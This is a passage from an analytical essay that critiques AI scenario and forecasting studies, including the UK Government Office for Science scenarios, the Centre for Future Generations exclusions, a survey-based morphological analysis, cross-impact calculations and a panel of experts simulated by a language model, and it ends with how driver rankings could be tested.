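A stronger objection concerns the structure of the models. A sensitivity analysis can show what happens if φ is higher, but not what happens if the equation has the wrong form or leaves out a driver, as Epoch acknowledges about *GATE*. One partial remedy is to model the disputed link in two ways. For instance, Whitfill and Wu's data fit both a world where AI researchers can make up for scarce chips and one where they can't. An analyst could run the study once for each. If the same driver ranks first both times, the dispute doesn't affect the choice of what to watch. If chip supply ranks first in one version and automated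 research in the other, whether researchers can make up for scarce chips is itself a critical uncertainty.

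## What AI foresight projects have found and how far the methods have been tested

At least three projects have used foresight methods to work out which uncertainties about AI matter most. In 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science wrote a set of scenarios for 2030, which it updated in 2026. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) finished its own set in 2025. For *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) surveyed people who work on AI and grouped their answers into four futures.

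All three used morphological analysis, which captures dependence only when two states can't occur together. In the boom-or-bust example, all eight combinations of the three conditions are possible, so an analyst would keep them all, even though the two extreme ones have more than half of the total probability.

### The British scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) uses five critical uncertainties: how capable AI systems become, who owns them and can use them, how safe they are, how widely people use them, and how far countries cooperate. Two extreme outcomes for each give 32 combinations. The team tested all 40 pairs of outcomes from different uncertainties. Ruling out a pair eliminates the eight combinations that contain it. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

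The office scored the five scenarios from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The experts weren't voting on which futures were most likely, and the office treats likelihood as outside its scope.

| Uncertainty | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
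| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Cooperation never scores above 3, probably because of how the office chose the scenarios. It left out any UK government action so that officials could test policies against each future, and it deliberately avoided largely benign futures. Officials can use the scenarios to find weak policies, but not to learn how strong cooperation would affect safety or the pace of progress.

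Capability and use vary separately in this first set of scenarios. One scenario with the highest capability score has a 2 for use, and another has a 5. The 2026 edition generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, because more reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. The Government Office for Science concedes that restricted access, regulation or cultural resistance could keep adoption low even if AI becomes very capable. Adoption also affects capability, because it brings in revenue that pays for compute. Progress might therefore soon slow in a future where AI is capable but little used.

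The 2026 edition has six uncertainties. The office reviewed the original five and decided that they still captured the main ones, but it separated job losses from adoption. Two of the new scenarios show that folding constraints such as compute and data into the capability axis hides why progress slows. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, and progress slows after 2028 in both. In Slow Burn, the causes are scarce compute, the limits of current model designs and a lack of good data for specialised work. In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and makes compute scarce.

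These are separate critical uncertainties with different warning signs. A forecaster would see signs of a conflict in chip shipments and signs of the limits of current designs in disappointing results from large training runs.

The scores also can't be compared between editions. In the 2026 edition, even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially more capable than those available at the time. Six axes with two extremes each would give 64 combinations, but the office describes its update mainly as rewriting earlier themes with new evidence. It added one scenario with entirely new themes, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. That is sensible for an audience of policymakers, but it means the choice of scenarios reflects what officials need to think about as well as what the analysis found.

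### A filter for independence

CFG worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. It began with 25 parameters, chosen for how much they could change major decisions about investment, research or international agreements. It then kept the nine that it considered as independent of one another as possible in cause and effect:

- AI agents do routine office tasks reliably.
- AI systems can speed up AI research at least threefold.
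- Guardrails prevent large-scale misuse.
- A known method keeps AI systems aligned even when people can no longer judge their work.
- The United States has only a narrow lead over China.
- One developer is a clear front-runner.
- Anyone can download very powerful models.
- The United States and China escalate their AI rivalry.
- At least 20 countries or regions sign a binding safety agreement.

The filter excluded chip supply, the limited stock of training text (the "data wall") and a global economic crisis as "upstream". CFG explains that each would change the probability of automated AI research, so a capability forecaster would want to keep them.

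The remaining nine aren't independent either, as CFG's notes show. A large American lead could reduce the pressure for an arms race, downloadable models limit how far ahead one developer can get, and serious misuse could affect the chances of both a race and an agreement.

Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG looked at pairs and triplets and describes four exclusions.

| Excluded combination | CFG's reason |
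|---|---|
| No automated research, no scalable alignment method | Alignment matters less if AI is less capable |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no agreement | The first two can't both be true without an agreement |
| Powerful downloadable models, inadequate guardrails | Futures with misuse matter more for policy |
| Escalating US–China rivalry, no automated research | AI wouldn't become a security priority without rapid gains |

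These exclusions alone would leave 210 combinations. Automated research, alignment and rivalry can combine in five of eight ways. The front-runner, the American lead and the agreement can combine in seven of eight ways, and downloadable models and guardrails in three of four. Useful agents can be present or absent, so the total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210. CFG then grouped the remaining combinations into roughly ten typical scenarios.

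Automated research occurs in half of the original 512 combinations but in 168 (80%) of the 210 left after the exclusions. The exclusions therefore tilted the set towards automated research before anyone had estimated how likely it was. The share of combinations isn't a probability, though, and the grouping may have restored some balance.

Read literally, the first exclusion rules out even the world of April 2025, when CFG was writing, because nobody then had a method for aligning systems beyond human judgement and AI hadn't made research three times as fast. CFG excludes such futures on the grounds that alignment matters less in them. That would justify leaving alignment out of their descriptions, but not removing the futures themselves.

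The fourth exclusion has a different weakness. CFG counts government investments of more than $10 billion on both sides as part of escalating rivalry, but a government that expects automated research in two years has good reason to start spending before then.

The second exclusion depends on what a narrow American lead means, and CFG gives two opposite definitions. Its list of parameters defines it as the leading American developer being less than one year ahead of the leading Chinese one, but its explanation of the exclusion defines it as the United States being at least one year ahead. Under the first definition, the exclusion makes sense for an American front-runner, which can't be a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of China, though a Chinese front-runner would still be possible. Under the second, any future with an American front-runner also has a narrow American lead,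 so the rule would remove all such futures that have no international agreement.

The third exclusion also seems to be reversed. CFG says it left out futures in which powerful downloadable models don't lead to misuse, but the combination it printed pairs such models with inadequate guardrails, which is the case it wanted to keep. Either version removes 128 of the 512 combinations, so counting them wouldn't reveal the mistake. But under the printed version, every remaining future with powerful downloadable models would have adequate guardrails instead of inadequate ones.

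These may be mistakes in the write-up that never affected the scenarios. Readers can find them only because CFG published its definitions and rules, which it offers as a transparent record and not as a method for others to copy. Mistakes like these are a good reason for an analyst to have a second person apply the written rules to the full list before anyone writes a scenario.

### The cross-impact study that wasn't quite one

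Koessler and Schuett reviewed cross-impact analysis for AI companies and cited one study that applied it to the future of AI. That study is the survey by Kilian and colleagues, which appeared as a manuscript in 2022 and in the journal *Futures* in 2023. Kilian and colleagues, however, call their method general morphological analysis.

They divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as how fast the transition to advanced AI is, who develops it and how well governments regulate it. Each dimension has three or four conditions. They counted 47 conditions in total, which can combine in more than 15 million ways. They asked researchers, risk analysts and members of online AI safety forums to rate how likely each condition is and how it would affect security and stability. They received 79 surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many people found harder to judge.

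These five conditions had the highest average impact.

| Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| A fast, abrupt transition to advanced AI | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| An AI arms race | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| AI systems that seek influence | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Declining safety standards at companies | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Advanced AI in under 20 years | 0.78 | 0.42 |

A fast transition and an early arrival describe the growth of capabilities, which is the outcome a forecaster wants to explain, so this isn't a ranking of what drives AI capabilities. The dimension closest to a list of drivers is "accelerants", which includes a new insight into intelligence and a compute overhang, a stock of spare computing power that better algorithms could suddenly put to use. Respondents thought the new insight more likely than the overhang (0.71 against 0.56) but gave the overhang a much higher impact (0.71 against 0.30).

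The likelihoods add little to the ranking because all the averages fall between 0.27 and 0.78, so p(1 − p), the measure of unpredictability used earlier, varies only from 0.17 to 0.25. Averaging also hides disagreement. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone was unsure, or that half the respondents said 0.1 and the other half 0.9. People with only basic knowledge of the field gave the most extreme and variable ratings.

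The likelihoods also cannot be probabilities. The three mutually exclusive timelines for advanced AI, under 20 years, 20 to 40 years, and more than 40 years, got 0.42, 0.66 and 0.43, which add up to 1.51. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives about 0.28, 0.44 and 0.28. The middle option is still the highest, but it is now below 0.5.

The most important difference from Gordon's method is in the matrix. Gordon asks how one event would change the probability of another. Kilian and colleagues had respondents rate every condition independently, then filled each cell with the average of the two conditions' ratings. For instance, artificial general intelligence has a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive transition, in which governments and companies race to develop it, has a likelihood of 0.55, so their cell is 0.53.

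Two events can't happen together more often than the less likely one happens, so their joint probability can't exceed 0.51. If they were independent, it would be 0.51 × 0.55 = 0.28. The average of two different numbers is always higher than the smaller one, so averaging unequal ratings can never give a valid joint probability.

Averaging also ignores how two conditions are related. A fast transition would score 0.435 when paired with advanced AI arriving in under 20 years, and 0.44 when paired with an arrival more than 40 years away. Yet the study found a strong negative correlation between a fast transition and the later date.

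Kilian and colleagues looked for dependence by calculating correlations from the ratings. They report correlations of 0.993 between race dynamics and the type of developer, and −0.9 between accelerants and international governance. These figures show which conditions people rated alike, which can happen for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, worry about AI may lead someone to give high scores to both an arms race and technical failures, even if they don't believe that either affects the other.

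A clustering program next sorted the pairs into four groups with similar scores, and the researchers developed their scenarios from these groups. In the first scenario, progress is slow and countries are isolated. In the second, technology companies take over much of the power of states. In the third, networks of less capable AI systems develop in unexpected ways. In the fourth, there is an arms race and a country outside the West makes a sudden leap. The scenarios are readable and quite different from one another, but conditions with similar scores can still be a poor match. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that the second scenario contains conditions negatively correlated with its main features, such as good safety standards in a hostile international climate.

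The survey is useful evidence of what people feared in 2022. Forecasters can't use it to estimate how much a change in one driver would alter another, because nobody asked the respondents about that.

### Testing the arithmetic

In 1968, Gordon and Hayward published *Initial experiments with the cross-impact matrix method of forecasting*. In 2023, Koessler and Schuett found theoretical arguments that cross-impact analysis is accurate, but no empirical studies testing this. Running a matrix a thousand times, as Gordon and Hayward's program did, shows what a panel's judgements imply, but not whether they are right.

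Mphahlele and colleagues tested only the calculation. They took two matrices from earlier publications, one with three events and one with ten, and revised the initial probabilities using two methods. The first was a simulation like Gordon's, run 500 times. The second used equations that Murray Turoff proposed in 1972 and repeatedly treated the event closest to certain or impossible as settled, then recalculated the probabilities of the rest.

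With three events, both methods gave the same ranking. With ten, they disagreed sharply. The table shows some of the revised probabilities.

| Event | Original | Simulation | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Event 4 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Event 5 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Event 10 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.26 |

Mphahlele and colleagues then ranked the ten events by "expected impact" and compared the rankings from the simulation and from the equations with the one from the original probabilities. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, the simulation's ranking scored 0.919. The equations' ranking scored −0.191, which means it had almost no relation to the original.

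The simulation stayed closer to the experts' views, although it still more than doubled the probability of event 10. This doesn't make it more accurate, because the experts could have been wrong. Mphahlele and colleagues don't claim that either method is better, and they didn't compare either one with real events.

The ranking also doesn't identify drivers, because it orders events by how strongly others affect them. Each column of the matrix shows how one event affects the others, and each row shows how the others affect it. The formula adds up each row, so Event 7, which influences four other events but is influenced by none, scores zero. To find drivers, an analyst would have to add up the columns instead. The experiment still shows that the calculation can reorder a list.

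Only two matrices went into the comparison, so it doesn't tell us how often such disagreements occur.

### Panels played by a language model

Finding and questioning experts is the slowest part of most of these methods. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026), which hasn't been peer reviewed, replaced the experts with a single language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The model played five specialists, who covered policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs as they discussed Germany's energy transition up to 2050.

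For a cross-impact balance study, the simulated panel chose 15 factors with three possible states each, then scored how each state of one factor influences each state of every other factor. That takes 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores, because each ordered pair of factors has nine combinations of states. At two minutes per score, a human panel would need 63 hours. The simulated experts were instructed to be argumentative and not to agree too quickly, and the transcripts run to more than 250,000 words. Anyone who doubts a score can look up the reasoning given for it, which is rarely possible after a human workshop.

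But one model plays all five experts, so its training shapes all their opinions. If the model overrates hydrogen, the policy expert and the technology expert will probably both overrate it, and their agreement is weak evidence. Ross and Ross mention that different AI models could play the different experts. This would help to the extent that the models make different mistakes, though models trained on much the same text may share many of them.

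The study allows for errors in the scores. The simulated panel rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5, and the software then varied the scores at random over 10,000 runs, by larger amounts where confidence was low. This can show whether a result depends on a few unreliable scores, but it can't detect a bias shared across the panel. The random changes raise scores as often as they lower them, whereas a shared bias would shift scores in the same direction each time.

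The methods and results include no comparison with a human panel. In a simple comparison, human experts could fill in 100 of the 1,890 scores without seeing the model's answers. The researchers could then check whether the disagreement between the model and the humans was larger than the disagreement between two human panels. Testing the scores against events is harder because the scenarios run to 2050, and a model told to answer as if it were 2015 has already been trained on text about later events.

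Until someone makes such a comparison, a simulated panel seems best suited to preparation. It could draft definitions for people to correct or suggest factors that a human group has missed. It could also fill in the whole matrix so that human experts can spend their time on the scores that most affect the result.

### How well people have forecast AI

Other forecasting methods have a longer record. Koessler and Schuett report that for short-term forecasts and known quantities, the Delphi technique is usually more accurate than averaging individual judgements or holding an unstructured discussion. They found only one long-term study, a 30-year forecast of the American mental health profession. Its participants correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 possible developments would happen.

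Someone tossing a coin would do that well less than 2% of the time. But chance is a weak baseline, because if most of the 18 developments happened, a person who answered "yes" every time might have done just as well. The participants also judged each development separately, so the study tests something like initial probabilities, not conditional ones.

The record for AI is much shorter. In a report drafted largely by language models under human direction, Sarma and colleagues write that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70 of a hundred events given a 70% chance occur. Nobody can check this for forecasts of AGI while AGI remains in the future.

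Revisions give some indication of how firm forecasts are. Sarma and colleagues describe a large 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Rapid AI progress between the two surveys could justify large revisions. But changing the wording of a question without changing its definition can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, so part of the uncertainty comes from the questionnaire.

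Forecasts of test results can be checked sooner. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A later grading of the scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, judged its pace too fast. Both findings can be true, because an outcome can fall between a cautious forecast and a bold one. A panel of only cautious experts, or only people who shared the scenario's expectations, would have erred in one direction.

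These results concern the pace of AI progress, and a forecaster can get the pace right while being wrong about its drivers. Suppose a panel expects compute to grow fourfold and algorithms to become three times as efficient, which together multiply effective compute by 12. If compute triples and algorithms become four times as efficient, the panel's forecast for effective compute is still correct, even though both of its component forecasts are wrong. The panel could not tell from the correct total whether chips or research deserved more attention.

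### What it would take to test a ranking

None of the projects described here has compared a ranking of AI drivers with what happened afterwards. The closest is the 2026 review in which the Government Office for Science judged that its original five uncertainties were still the relevant ones, but it didn't measure which of them had made the most difference since 2023.

A driver's influence, q1 − q0, is hard to test partly because it compares two futures, only one of which happens. If chip supply keeps growing, researchers can check the panel's q1 against events, but they can't observe what would have happened if growth had stopped.

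Researchers can get around this by asking many questions. They could have one group forecast outcomes without information about a driver, and another group forecast them after being told how the driver turned out. If the driver matters, the second group's squared errors should be smaller on average. In the earlier example, knowing whether researchers had found a more efficient training method should reduce the expected squared error by 0.0225.

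Luck can outweigh such a small gain on any single question. Suppose the new method arrives and the outcome still doesn't happen. The informed forecaster, who said 0.80, has a squared error of 0.64, while the uninformed one, who said 0.65, has an error of 0.42. The gain on questions like this one has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Researchers would need about 150 independent questions before the average gain was twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a result seriously.

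Proving that the training method deserves a higher rank than chip supply would be far harder, because chip supply should reduce the error by almost as much (0.017). If researchers tested the two drivers on separate sets of questions, they would need roughly 4,000 questions for each. AI progress doesn't provide thousands of independent questions, and because its drivers are linked, many forecasts would succeed or fail together.

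Stronger drivers take fewer questions to test. About 30 would be enough in the example where chip output raised the probability of the outcome from 0.2 to 0.8. Researchers might therefore learn whether a panel can distinguish a major driver from an irrelevant one, but probably not whether it has ranked its third and fourth drivers correctly.

Researchers could start with the five events from the futures wheels, which have a forecast date of 31 December 2027. One panel would write down its initial and conditional probabilities beforehand, and a second would do the same without seeing the first panel's answers. Comparing the two sets would immediately show whether the ranking depends on who is on the panel. In early 2028, both panels could score their initial probabilities and those conditional on events that had happened. Five events are too few to prove much, but if each panel kept its original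 answers, researchers could combine the scores with those from other studies.
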